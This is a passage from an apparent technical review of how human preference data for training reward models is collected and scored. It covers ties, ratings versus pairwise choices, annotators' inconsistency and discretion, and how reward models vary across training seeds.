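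A tie can also mean several things. On public websites where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) counts 18.7 per cent of votes as ties and another 17.0 per cent as "both are bad". If there had been only one box for ties, both sets of voters would probably have ticked it. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that draws were 37 per cent more common on very easy questions and 35 per cent more common on highly objective ones. Closeness in the chatbots' overall ratings made almost no difference. Tang and colleagues studied how to rate chatbots, not how to train reward models. Still, two correct answers to an easy question deserve equally high rewards and two bad answers deserve equally low ones, and a tie alone doesn't distinguish these cases. "Can't tell" may only mean that the annotator lacked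 the knowledge to judge. Separate boxes for these answers are easy to add, and a team can merge them later.

### How often ratings and choices disagree

Bansal and colleagues showed early on that format matters for language models. They took 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model. One group of 13 online workers rated each response from 1 to 7, and another group of 13 compared the pairs directly, with "equal" as an option (the paper calls these comparisons "rankings"). The researchers then turned the ratings into preferences by counting the higher-rated response in each pair as the winner and equal ratings as a tie.

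The paper's introduction lists the disagreement between formats as 58 per cent for humans and 59.4 per cent for GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model that judged about 42,000 pairs in both formats. The detailed tables reverse these two figures, and an appendix also lists 58 per cent for GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the figures in the introduction are probably swapped.

Both figures count a tie in one format and a choice in the other as a disagreement. The results for humans, as percentages of all pairs, were:

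| | Direct answer: equal | Direct answer: response 1 | Direct answer: response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings equal | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| Ratings favour response 1 | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| Ratings favour response 2 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

Agreement between ratings and choices was poor. They matched in 41 per cent of pairs, while two unrelated sets of answers with the same shares of ties and wins would have matched in 33 per cent. In 45 per cent of pairs, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. The formats directly contradicted each other, by picking opposite winners, in only 14.2 per cent of pairs (8.9 per cent for GPT-3.5-Turbo).

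It is unclear how much of this disagreement is due to the format, because different people used each one. Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's choices with the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7 per cent agreement. Scored the same way, the ratings and choices in the table agree 63 per cent of the time. People using a single format therefore disagreed about as much as the ratings and choices did. But the table pools several annotators on each side, which should reduce noise and raise agreement, so the format may still have had some effect.

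GPT-3.5-Turbo gave both kinds of answer, so differences between people cannot explain its disagreement. However, the researchers showed it each pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever its choice flipped. Its sensitivity to order therefore also contributed to the 58 per cent.

In a further test, annotators rated both responses side by side. The preferences implied by these ratings disagreed with those from the separate ratings in 58 per cent of pairs, so viewing responses together may matter as much as whether people answer with a number or a choice. Repeating the original rating task with new annotators would show how much disagreement arises when the task stays the same.

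### Preference reversal

The same person can rank two options differently depending on how they answer. Lichtenstein and Slovic described this effect, called preference reversal, in 1971. For example, a bet with a 90 per cent chance of winning $10 and a bet with a 10 per cent chance of winning $90 are each worth $9 on average. Many people choose the first kind of bet when asked which they would rather play, yet put a higher price on the second. One explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning.

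Careless mistakes would produce reversals in both directions, but most of the reversals with bets go in the same direction. In reward learning, adding more annotators would therefore not necessarily make ratings and choices agree. If rating draws attention to one quality and choosing draws attention to another, the two methods could produce different reward functions even with very large datasets.

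Bansal and colleagues' figure of 14.2 per cent does not demonstrate this effect, because no annotator used both formats. Their explanation of what each format favours is also inconsistent. According to the abstract, people rate denser responses higher but prefer accuracy when choosing. In an example in the main text, however, the people choosing preferred the denser response and the people rating marked it down. A proper test would have the same people judge responses that differ in a known way, using both formats some time apart.

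### Judging a system in the format that trained it

Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices and another on its ratings. Each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca-7B responses to each of 553 new instructions. Annotators then compared the picks with responses from an older OpenAI model, and a tie counted as half a point.

An invented example shows how the format of the evaluation can decide the winner. Suppose people pay most attention to accuracy when choosing and to detail when rating. The reward model trained on choices then picks accurate responses, and the one trained on ratings picks detailed ones. Over 100 instructions, the results might be:

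| Reward model trained on | Judged by choices (win / tie / loss) | Score | Judged by ratings (win / tie / loss) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices | 50 / 10 / 40 | 55% | 30 / 40 / 30 | 50% |
| Ratings | 40 / 10 / 50 | 45% | 35 / 40 / 25 | 55% |

Each system wins when the evaluation rewards what its training rewarded.

The real results support only half of this pattern. When humans judged by choosing, Alpaca-7B on its own scored 33.9 per cent, the system trained on ratings 39.2 and the system trained on choices 45.1. When humans judged by rating, training on ratings added 5.0 points and training on choices added 4.3. With 553 instructions, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the 0.7-point lead for ratings could easily be chance. Ratings also produce more ties, which pull every score towards 50 per cent, so the rating-based evaluation may have been less sensitive to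 differences between the systems.

### Ratings and preferences on the same responses

Most datasets contain either ratings or preferences, so comparing the two formats usually also means comparing different prompts, responses and annotators. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected both for the same responses in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators first rated each of two responses on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities. They then chose one of six preferences, ranging from the first response being much better to the second being much better, or said that neither response was valid. The researchers left out a tie option so that annotators would look closely at small differences.

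Ties also arose when annotators disagreed and their preferences averaged out near zero. The researchers dropped these pairs, which made up 22 per cent of the total. They also kept only the three most similar answers for each pair and removed the 10 per cent of pairs where even those were far apart. The agreement score rose from 0.489 to 0.878, though selecting similar answers would raise it in any case.

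The correlation between the preferences and the difference in helpfulness ratings was 0.90. This looks very different from Bansal and colleagues' result, but here the same annotators had just rated the responses before comparing them, and the filtering removed many disagreements. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5 per cent of cases, which the five-point scale did not capture.

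Wang and colleagues then trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a Meta language model, and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons with known answers:

| Training data | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | Squared error | 93.0 |
| Preferences | Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
| Preferences | Margin | 91.5 |
| Preferences | Scaled | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then preferences | Scaled | 93.7 |

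The best rating model scored only 0.3 points higher than the best preference model. Models trained on the same preferences with the plain and scaled losses differed by 1.2 points, four times as much. A team that tried only the plain loss would have reported a 1.5-point advantage for ratings, even though most of it arose because the plain loss ignores the strength of the preferences.

Comparing ratings and choices from different datasets could have been much more misleading. Wang and colleagues note that on the hardest chat questions in RewardBench, Llama-3-70B scored above 80 per cent after training on HelpSteer2's ratings, but no more than 60 after training on any of three other datasets. One of the three, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, contains choices. Someone comparing it with HelpSteer2 might have attributed the 20-point lead to the use of ratings, when it probably had more to do with the quality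 of the data.

The small differences in the table should be interpreted cautiously because each method has only one score, with no error bars, and the limited number of test questions alone adds an error of about half a point. The gain from combining formats is plausible because the preferences separate responses that received the same rating, but the experiment needs to be repeated with several seeds.

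### Newer comparisons with human annotators

No format consistently performed best in the 2025 and 2026 comparisons considered here, which test different formats against different standards. The strongest case for a richer format comes from Whitfill and Slocum, who asked people how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. Five annotators gave more than 25,000 of these answers and reported that each answer took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than a plain choice. The loss is the square of the gap between the stated amount and the difference in reward between the two responses.

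In one experiment, annotators judged two models that differed on only three prompts, then said which model they preferred overall. Training on strength of preference selected the preferred model in 90 per cent of 401 cases, compared with 83 per cent for training on choices. This is good evidence that strength of preference helps with trade-offs between prompts, because the test used the annotators' overall preference rather than either format's own score.

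The results from full-scale training are less clear. On new pairs, models trained on stated payment amounts and models trained on choices produced the preferred response about equally often (51.6 and 51.1 per cent). Training on amounts did better, at 56.7 against 52.8 per cent, when the researchers weighted each pair by the stated amount, but that weighting favours training on amounts. Training on choices did better on pairs that differed only in style. The payments were also hypothetical, and research on preference reversal suggests that the amounts people state will not always match their choices.

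Simulations also suggest that information about preference strength can reduce the amount of data needed. Kaufmann and colleagues' ranking method matched plain Bradley–Terry training with 61 to 83 per cent of the data. However, the choices and response times in those tests were artificial, and real response times are a noisier measure of preference strength.

For robots, the formats differ more in how much work they take. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets users compare groups of behaviours instead of pairs. Across six simulated robotics tasks, this raised the final return by 69 per cent, and expert users supplied 87 per cent more preferences. But one group comparison yields many preferences, so the extra preferences are not all independent judgements. Users could also choose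 what to compare, which may account for part of the gain.

*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) compared ways for people with paralysis to tell an assistive robot what they want. A questionnaire took about 4 minutes and spoken or written feedback about 6. Participants comparing pairs became severely tired and completed about 41 of a possible 153 comparisons before the 30-minute limit. A team learning a reward function for one such user may therefore have to rule out pairwise choice, even if it works well with a large pool of paid annotators.

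## The annotators: stability, instructions and training

Some of the disagreement Bansal and colleagues found between ratings and choices may have come from annotators who would have contradicted themselves if asked again. A difference between formats, question wordings or groups of annotators means little unless it is larger than this variation in each annotator's own answers. Most preference datasets can't be used to measure that variation, because the same person rarely judges the same output twice.

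The obvious measure of an annotator's stability is test-retest consistency, the share of items on which a person repeats an earlier answer. It is hard to interpret because answers can change for several reasons, and someone who misunderstood the question can still give the same answer twice.

### Why an answer changes

Survey researchers have known about the problem since 1964, when Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions barely correlated with their own earlier answers. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and answered out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this research to reward learning and sorts annotators' answers into four types. The paper's examples below come from PRISM, a 2023 dataset in which people talked to several chatbots and rated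 the replies from 1 to 100. In each example, one person gave different scores to the same reply.

| Type | What lies behind the answer | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent opinion | Nothing; the form required an answer | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed opinion | Whichever considerations came to mind | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question, interpret with caution |
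| Misread task | Confusion or inattention | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | Fix the instructions or screen annotators |
| Stable preference | A real attitude, perhaps not fully settled | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 | Train on it |

The types affect a learned reward differently. An annotator with no opinion effectively chooses at random, which pulls the learned gap between two outputs towards zero. A constructed opinion still carries some information. If someone picks A three times out of four, depending on what comes to mind, the Bradley–Terry model can represent this as a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on it is often reasonable. As with preference reversal, hiring more annotators does not help if the wording or the screen makes everyone think of the same consideration. Nor does it help if the instructions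 lead everyone to misread the task.

Annotators can also form their preferences as they work. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) cites psychological research in which people facing unfamiliar decisions developed their preferences while making them. An annotator's first hundred answers may therefore reflect different preferences from her last hundred, and a retest would then show inconsistency even if she had been careful throughout.

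### Steady answers to different questions

A retest won't detect an annotator who consistently interprets a criterion in an unintended way. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another actionable. Each can apply that meaning consistently and get a perfect score on a retest.

Suppose 100 people compare an informative reply with a comforting one. Sixty think "helpful" means informative and choose that reply, while the other 40 think it means comforting and choose the other. The learned reward gap is log(60/40) = 0.41. It would be the same if all 100 were undecided and each picked the informative reply with a probability of 60 per cent. A retest would distinguish the two situations, since everyone with a fixed interpretation would repeat their answer, but only 52 per cent of the undecided people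 would (0.6² + 0.4²). However, perfect agreement on a retest would not reveal that people had interpreted "helpful" differently. If a second team happened to recruit 60 people who thought it meant comforting and 40 who thought it meant informative, its learned gap would be −0.41, and the finding would fail to reproduce even though every annotator in both studies was consistent.

People seem to attach different meanings to words such as "truthfulness". Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 PRISM participants' descriptions of how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was requested by 49 per cent of participants, and no other value by more than a quarter. Of those who requested truthfulness, some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion and some wanted unpopular views. The percentages are approximate, because two people who coded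 the same sample of descriptions agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Participants' descriptions of truthfulness may also differ from how they would apply it when rating a reply.

To find such differences, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they understood the criteria and testing statistically whether an item works differently across groups.

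### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues also looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PluriHarms, people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Neither dataset included a planned retest, so they searched for near-repeats, which are pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person. They used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. They kept pairs that scored at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody had rated the same prompt twice.

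A pair counted as inconsistent if its two scores differed by 15 points or more, which is about one standard deviation of the shifts in a single annotator's scores. By this rule, 136 of 683 candidate pairs in PRISM (19.9 per cent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 per cent) were inconsistent.

Both figures probably overstate how often people contradicted themselves. In PRISM, the search matched prompts, and several chatbots had answered each one. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical replies. In the other 70, the person may simply have liked one reply better. This probably also explains why an appendix reports 54.9 per cent inconsistency at the same threshold, from 43,933 pairs instead of 683. PRISM's opening turns alone contain roughly 40,000 pairs of different replies to the same prompt, so the larger set may consist mostly of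 ordinary preferences between chatbots.

The PluriHarms figure has a similar flaw. Its 673 observations come from 100 people and only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that four of the seven pairs differed in ways that should affect the rating. For example, one prompt asked how a school records grades, and its partner asked what personal details the school holds. According to the appendix, 106 observations showed a difference of more than 15 points in the direction the researchers expected. All 106 must be among the 240 observations classed as "inconsistent", and they make up 44 per cent of that group.

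The three pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings give better evidence. The same person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases and by 16 to 30 points in another 12.5 per cent. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to much the same request in different words.

Averaging over many people removes only some of this variation. Two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in software produced large individual differences in 22 per cent of cases, but their average ratings were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3. The two reactor prompts averaged 79.6 and 64.7, so a team that used the milder-sounding wording would have learned a lower harm score no matter how many annotators it hired.

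### Sorting the repeated cases

For a stricter test, the researchers narrowed the PRISM pairs to 44 in which the prompt, reply and chatbot were identical. The two scores in each pair differed by 35 points on average. The researchers classified 25 pairs as absent opinions, 14 as constructed opinions, 4 as misread tasks and 1 as a real but unsettled preference.

These numbers depend heavily on the researchers' judgement. One of their criteria was whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content. They decided that nobody could about a greeting, so they classified all 18 generic exchanges as absent opinions, a result that reflects the rule more than the annotators. But PRISM participants rated several replies together, so some participants might have given a greeting 50 because another chatbot's greeting was friendlier. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot observe what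 an annotator was thinking and that others might classify borderline cases differently.

The 44 cases also don't show how common instability is. The researchers selected them because the scores differed, and the paper does not give the number of identical items that received similar scores, which is needed to calculate test-retest consistency.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

Inconsistency would matter less if it were random, since the errors would largely cancel. To see whether it was, Ghafouri and colleagues gave each PluriHarms annotator a score for each theme, such as privacy or self-harm:

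inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random set of the same person's ratings.

A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, and the correlation between the ratio and mean harm rating was −0.65. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that difference, or 6.6 points, although the paper's abstract presents the full 13 points as the shift caused by filtering.

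To simulate small projects, the researchers then repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and labelled the prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. The paper reports that removing inconsistent annotators flipped this majority label for 18.6 per cent of prompts. An appendix lists 17 flipped prompts when only the more consistent half of annotators took part and 11 when only the less consistent half did, but it does not show how the percentage follows from these counts. Because keeping only the less consistent half also flipped labels, the comparison shows that the choice of annotators matters, but not that removing inconsistent annotators makes the labels more accurate.

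The ratio is questionable because it compares ratings of different prompts. Someone who gives every prompt about self-harm a score of 95 has a low ratio, while someone who separates requests for safety advice from requests for instructions has a higher one and may be the better judge. Removing people with high ratios could therefore discard careful distinctions as well as careless answers. Either way, it would make the labels stricter.

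Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered data, and they leave open whether doing so would help. Recruiting annotators by demographic, political or psychological characteristics is not an easy alternative, because these explained almost none of the variation in the ratio. The ratio varied more between themes than between people, so a team may learn more by finding the topics on which its annotators waver than by looking for unreliable individuals.

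### A retest after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* comes closer to an ordinary preference task. In this work (2026), 87 people compared two replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One reply drew on a stored profile of the person and the other did not. Ten participants returned three days later and judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. The researchers counted how often they preferred the same reply:

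| Original answer | Same reply preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

These people changed their judgments in about a third of cases, even though they were judging answers to their own questions, on which they should rarely lack an opinion. Some changes may have been mild, because the scale included "about the same" and switching to that option apparently counted as a change.

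Seventy-five comparisons from ten people give only a rough estimate. The overall rate has a standard error of more than 5 points even if every comparison is independent. The gap between "slightly" and "much" is 15 points with a standard error of about 11, so it could be due to chance, although it is in the expected direction.

Even an exact figure of 68 per cent for repeated answers would have more than one interpretation. Ignoring ties, suppose that a person chooses her favourite with probability p each time. She then repeats her answer with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.68 when p = 0.8. She could therefore have a fairly clear preference on every pair and express it four times out of five. Or she could have firm opinions on 36 per cent of pairs and choose at random on the rest, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. A third session would not distinguish the two, because under either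 explanation she would give the same answer all three times on 52 per cent of pairs. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) describes a study with ten sessions over two weeks, in which participants answered the same questions about who should receive a donated kidney. With that many repeats, researchers can begin to tell firm opinions from guesses.

The difference between these accounts also affects how to judge a reward model. The memory study's model predicted 72.8 per cent of held-out choices, a result reported as close to the 73.9 per cent retest rate for strong preferences. But a model can generally score higher than the retest rate. If people chose their favourite in every pair with the same probability, a retest rate of 73.9 per cent would imply that they chose it about 85 per cent of the time, and a model that always identified the favourite would score 85 per cent. The highest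 possible score would be 73.9 per cent only if people had firm opinions on some pairs and guessed on all the others.

After the retest, the researchers kept only pairs with a "much better" answer, which left 291 of 821 usable judgements. This is a defensible way to get clearer labels, but it makes the test easier. Another team that kept ties or slight preferences would probably report lower accuracy with an equally good model.

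### Stated priorities and rewarded features

People's general statements about what they want look much more stable than their judgements of particular replies. *PRISM-X* (2026) returned to 530 PRISM participants after about 22 months and showed them the instructions they had written for an ideal AI. Most (488, or 92 per cent) agreed that the text still represented their preferences. Participants could also edit the text, and the average edit was 57 characters. This is a less demanding test than a retest, because it is easy to agree with one's own words when rereading them.

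A stable statement may still be a poor guide to what someone rewards. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tested this on PRISM, where 1,396 people had rated the importance of seven attributes, such as factuality and safety, before scoring 29,347 replies. They compared replies to the same prompt using a model that, in simplified form, is

rating = conversation average + Σ (β_k + γ_k S_k) x_k + adjustments for chatbot and screen position + error.

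Here x_k is a measured feature of the reply, and S_k is how important the person said the matching attribute was. β_k is the usual effect of the feature on the rating, and γ_k is the extra effect for people who call the attribute important. Features without a matching attribute have only the β term. If people reward what they say they value, γ_k should be positive.

| Feature, increased by one standard deviation | Change in rating |
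|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Caution phrases | +0.05 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | −2.14 |

Length, formatting and refusals had some of the clearest associations with ratings, although the survey had not asked about them. Stated importance made little difference, with an average γ of 0.09 (standard error 0.08).

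The measured features were crude substitutes for the attributes, so it is too early to conclude that people do not know what they want. For factuality, for example, the researchers counted numbers and capitalised words, and this count barely tracked whether participants found a reply factual. When they instead used other participants' opinions of how factual, safe or creative each chatbot was, the average γ rose to 0.93. People who said they valued an attribute favoured chatbots that others considered strong on it. However, these opinions were averages for a whole chatbot, so they cannot show what made any particular reply seem factual.

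Participants who had asked for shorter replies in their comments gave length less weight, even when the request came from an earlier conversation, and those who had asked for longer replies gave it more. Their relative priorities among the seven attributes did not predict these differences. The finding needs confirmation, because the program that searched the comments found only about a fifth of such requests and the researchers added the analysis after writing their plan. Still, it suggests that a team that wants to know how much its annotators value length should ask them directly. Otherwise, an instruction to reward factual answers may produce a reward model that favours long ones.

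The study also shows that people with stable preferences can appear inconsistent when there is little data on each person, in this case a median of six conversations. The researchers split each person's conversations in half at random and estimated that person's feature weights from each half. The two sets of estimates had an average correlation of 0.02. When the researchers simulated people with stable differences of the size estimated from the full dataset, the correlation for length was still only 0.04.

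Personal information about annotators barely improved predictions of their preferences. A model fitted to all annotators ordered 65.8 per cent of held-out pairs correctly. Adding the most useful personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the whole group raised it by 1.11.

### Managing annotators

Instructions and training can reduce misread tasks and bring annotators' interpretations of a word closer together. Stiennon and colleagues took the copied summaries in Ziegler and colleagues' study as a sign that annotators had judged a different kind of quality from the one intended. In response, they collected comparisons in large batches between rounds of model training instead of continuously. They also gave annotators detailed instructions, training, regular feedback and the chat room, and monitored how often the annotators agreed with them.

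On a subset of the comparisons, annotators agreed with researchers 77% ± 2% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% ± 4% of the time. Since the annotators had come to agree with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed among themselves, more training towards the same standard could hardly have improved agreement much.

It is unclear how much of this was due to the new management, since the team changed several things at once. A raw agreement rate from the 2019 study would not settle the question either, because annotators there picked the best of four texts. Two people guessing at random would agree 25 per cent of the time on that task, compared with 50 per cent when choosing between two texts.

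Annotators who reach high agreement with researchers by learning to answer as the researchers would are passing on the researchers' preferences. This is appropriate when a team needs many labels that follow a definite standard, but less so when it wants to find out what the annotators themselves prefer, because training could remove the differences the team set out to measure. Training can even change the rule by which people combine gains and losses, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found with their delivery map.

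Even the most detailed instructions leave annotators some freedom. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) calls this freedom discretion and compares it with a judge's latitude in applying the law. In the paper's example, a user feels tired and has trouble concentrating. One reply reassures the user, another refers them to a doctor and a third lists possible illnesses, including a brain tumour. Instructions might tell annotators to value accuracy, referring users to experts and reducing anxiety. Annotators could all follow these instructions and still choose different replies, because the instructions do not say which principle comes first.

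Buyl and colleagues developed measures of how often principles conflict or do not settle which of two replies is better, which principles annotators favour in those cases, and how often annotators arbitrarily go against the principles. They applied these measures to two datasets of safety judgements, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, and concluded that annotators had too much discretion and often used it arbitrarily. Reward models trained on the judgements could closely reproduce the annotators' priorities, but language models trained with RLHF did not necessarily do so.

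Calling a choice arbitrary because it conflicts with a list of principles may be too strong, since the annotator may have had a good reason that the list omits. A team can reduce the ambiguity by ranking its principles or giving worked examples of conflicts. It should publish the ranking and examples with the general instructions so that a second team does not have to invent its own order of priority.

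### Knowing that the answers train an AI

Annotators may also change their answers because of what they think the answers are for. Treiman, Ho and Kool studied this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, so a player who rejects a low offer gives up money to enforce fairness.

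*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024) told some participants that their decisions in a game would train an AI. According to WashU Arts & Sciences, the researchers' college, there were five experiments, each with about 200 to 300 people and payouts of $1 to $6. People who believed they were training an AI held out for a fair share more often, even at a cost to themselves. They kept doing so after being told that their decisions were no longer used for training. An earlier paper, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, examined whether people would do this when the training brought them no benefit. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), by the same researchers, reports three more experiments on whether the change is an intuitive response to social norms or a deliberate attempt to gain from the trained system.

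These experiments did not involve comparing chatbot replies or fitting a reward model, so they do not show how large the effect would be in RLHF. But they raise the possibility that an annotator who knows the purpose of the task will choose the reply she thinks an AI should give rather than the one she would like to receive. For example, she might enjoy a flattering answer but vote against it because she does not want chatbots to flatter people.

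Either kind of answer can be appropriate. A developer setting general rules for a system may want the annotator's view of how it should behave, while one building a personal assistant may care more about what she likes. The memory study specified the second kind by asking participants to pick the answer they would prefer to receive. If a team doesn't specify which kind it wants, each annotator will decide for herself. The persistence of the effect also complicates retests and comparisons within one group, since people who have been told that they are training an AI may not go back to answering as they did before.

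## Training and scoring the reward model

Learned rewards and published scores vary even when a team trains reward models repeatedly on the same labels. The annotators cannot cause this variation, because the labels are fixed. If two reward models trained on the same ratings can differ by a point of accuracy, a one-point lead for a model trained on choices is weak evidence that choices work better than ratings.

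Four sources of variation remain when the labels are fixed:

| Source | What changes | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed | The language model underneath the reward model: its starting weights and the sample of text it learned from | Pretrain the language model again |
| Fine-tuning seed | The starting weights of the layer that produces the score, and the order of the labels | Train again from the same language model with a new seed |
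| Hardware and numerical effects | The order in which processors add and round numbers | Train again with the same seed |
| Scoring software | How the evaluation program cuts, pads, formats and groups the texts | Score the same trained model again under other settings |

Most teams download one pretrained language model and build on it, so they never see the effect of the pretraining seed.

### Twenty-five reward models from the same labels

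In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) varied the pretraining seed. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times at each of three sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each version five times on the same labels, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. One task used the forum summaries of Stiennon and colleagues, and another used dialogues in which annotators chose the more helpful reply.

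The 25 reward models were hard to tell apart by their accuracy on held-out comparisons from the same datasets. At the largest size, accuracy averaged 71.4 per cent on summaries and 69.2 per cent on dialogues, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 percentage points.

The reward models differed more when scoring new outputs. In best-of-n selection, a language model generates n outputs and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Given 16 outputs, two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different ones more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size. Several of the 16 may have been about equally good, so this doesn't mean that half the picks were bad. But reward models with a different pretraining seed also gave the picked output a much lower score than the model that picked it did. Those with the same pretraining seed but a different fine-tuning seed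 gave scores closer to the original, which was too high. Changing only the fine-tuning seed therefore understates how uncertain a reward is.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a policy, the language model that learns to score highly, against one reward model and regularly checked how similarly the others ranked its outputs. Agreement fell as the policy adapted to that reward model's quirks, especially when the penalty for straying from the original language model was weak and the pretraining seeds differed.

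Averaging five reward models with different pretraining seeds improved best-of-n selection on summaries. The selected outputs beat the original model's outputs 90 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for five models that differed only in fine-tuning seed and 85.3 per cent for a single model. However, a larger reward model trained on the same data judged these comparisons, and it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors.

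Averaging cannot remove an error that every reward model makes. After reinforcement learning, about half of the dialogue replies contained lists, compared with 8 per cent of the replies in the labelled data. Summaries doubled in length and copied twice as much from the source. Annotators had slightly favoured copying, and training greatly amplified that preference. Agreement between seeds therefore does not prove that the reward is right, because a flaw in the elicitation protocol can affect every reward model trained on its labels.

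These were small models by current standards. The newer experiments below support the finding about fine-tuning seeds, but they don't vary the pretraining seed of a reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues released all 15 pretrained versions, so other teams can repeat the comparison on T5 without pretraining new models.

### New seeds and repeated seeds

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, separated the fine-tuning seed from hardware effects. They trained reward models from one language model with 8 billion parameters, first with five different seeds and then five times with seed 42. They scored all of them on *RewardBench 2* (2025), the successor to the benchmark that Wang and colleagues used. The table gives standard deviations in percentage points:

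| Subset of the benchmark | Five different seeds | Five runs of seed 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Focus | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Mathematics | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| Precise instruction-following | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| Safety | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Ties | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| Average of the six | 1.1 | 0.4 |

Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but the difference between the columns is too large to be explained by the small samples. Most of the variation came from the seed, and it was greatest on the Ties subset, which tests how a reward model handles answers of similar quality. Most of this variation disappears in the average, because a seed that does badly on one subset may do well on another. A study of whether annotators should have a tie option would probably look at the Ties subset, where a single run is least reliable.

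Rerunning training with the same seed can reproduce an unusually good or bad result. On Safety, the five runs of seed 42 improved on the untrained model by an average of 54.6 points, compared with 45.3 for the five different seeds. A team that published the result for seed 42 would have overstated the typical gain by about 9 points, and anyone who reran its code with the same seed would have confirmed the inflated figure.

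Melikidze and colleagues treat a difference of 2 points on RewardBench 2 as significant. With a standard deviation of 1.1 points, two single runs of the same method would differ by at least that much about one time in five, so the threshold is lenient.

Recent experiments on language models show the same pattern, though they are only indirect evidence about reward models. In *CaveBench* (2026), two seeds of one preference-training method scored 35.0 and 41.5 per cent on physical-reasoning questions involving four events, but scored identically on questions involving six. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained three language models by five methods with three seeds each. The typical standard deviation between seeds on a score for agreement with Democratic positions ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and method. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by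 Finetuning* (2025) measured cognitive biases and found that some seeds produced almost none of a given bias while others produced much more, but averaging over seeds restored a stable pattern.

### Why raw scores exaggerate disagreement

The obvious way to measure disagreement between reward models is to give them all the same output and compare the scores. This can be misleading, because the Bradley–Terry model leaves the zero point of the rewards open, and the zero point can even be different for each prompt. If r(x, y) is the reward for output y to prompt x, then

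r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x)

fits the labels exactly as well, whatever the values of C(x). Suppose two reward models score four outputs:

| Prompt | Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Variance of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 2 | 7 | 12.5 |
| First | B | 1 | 6 | 12.5 |
| Second | C | 0 | −3 | 4.5 |
| Second | D | 3 | 0 | 4.5 |

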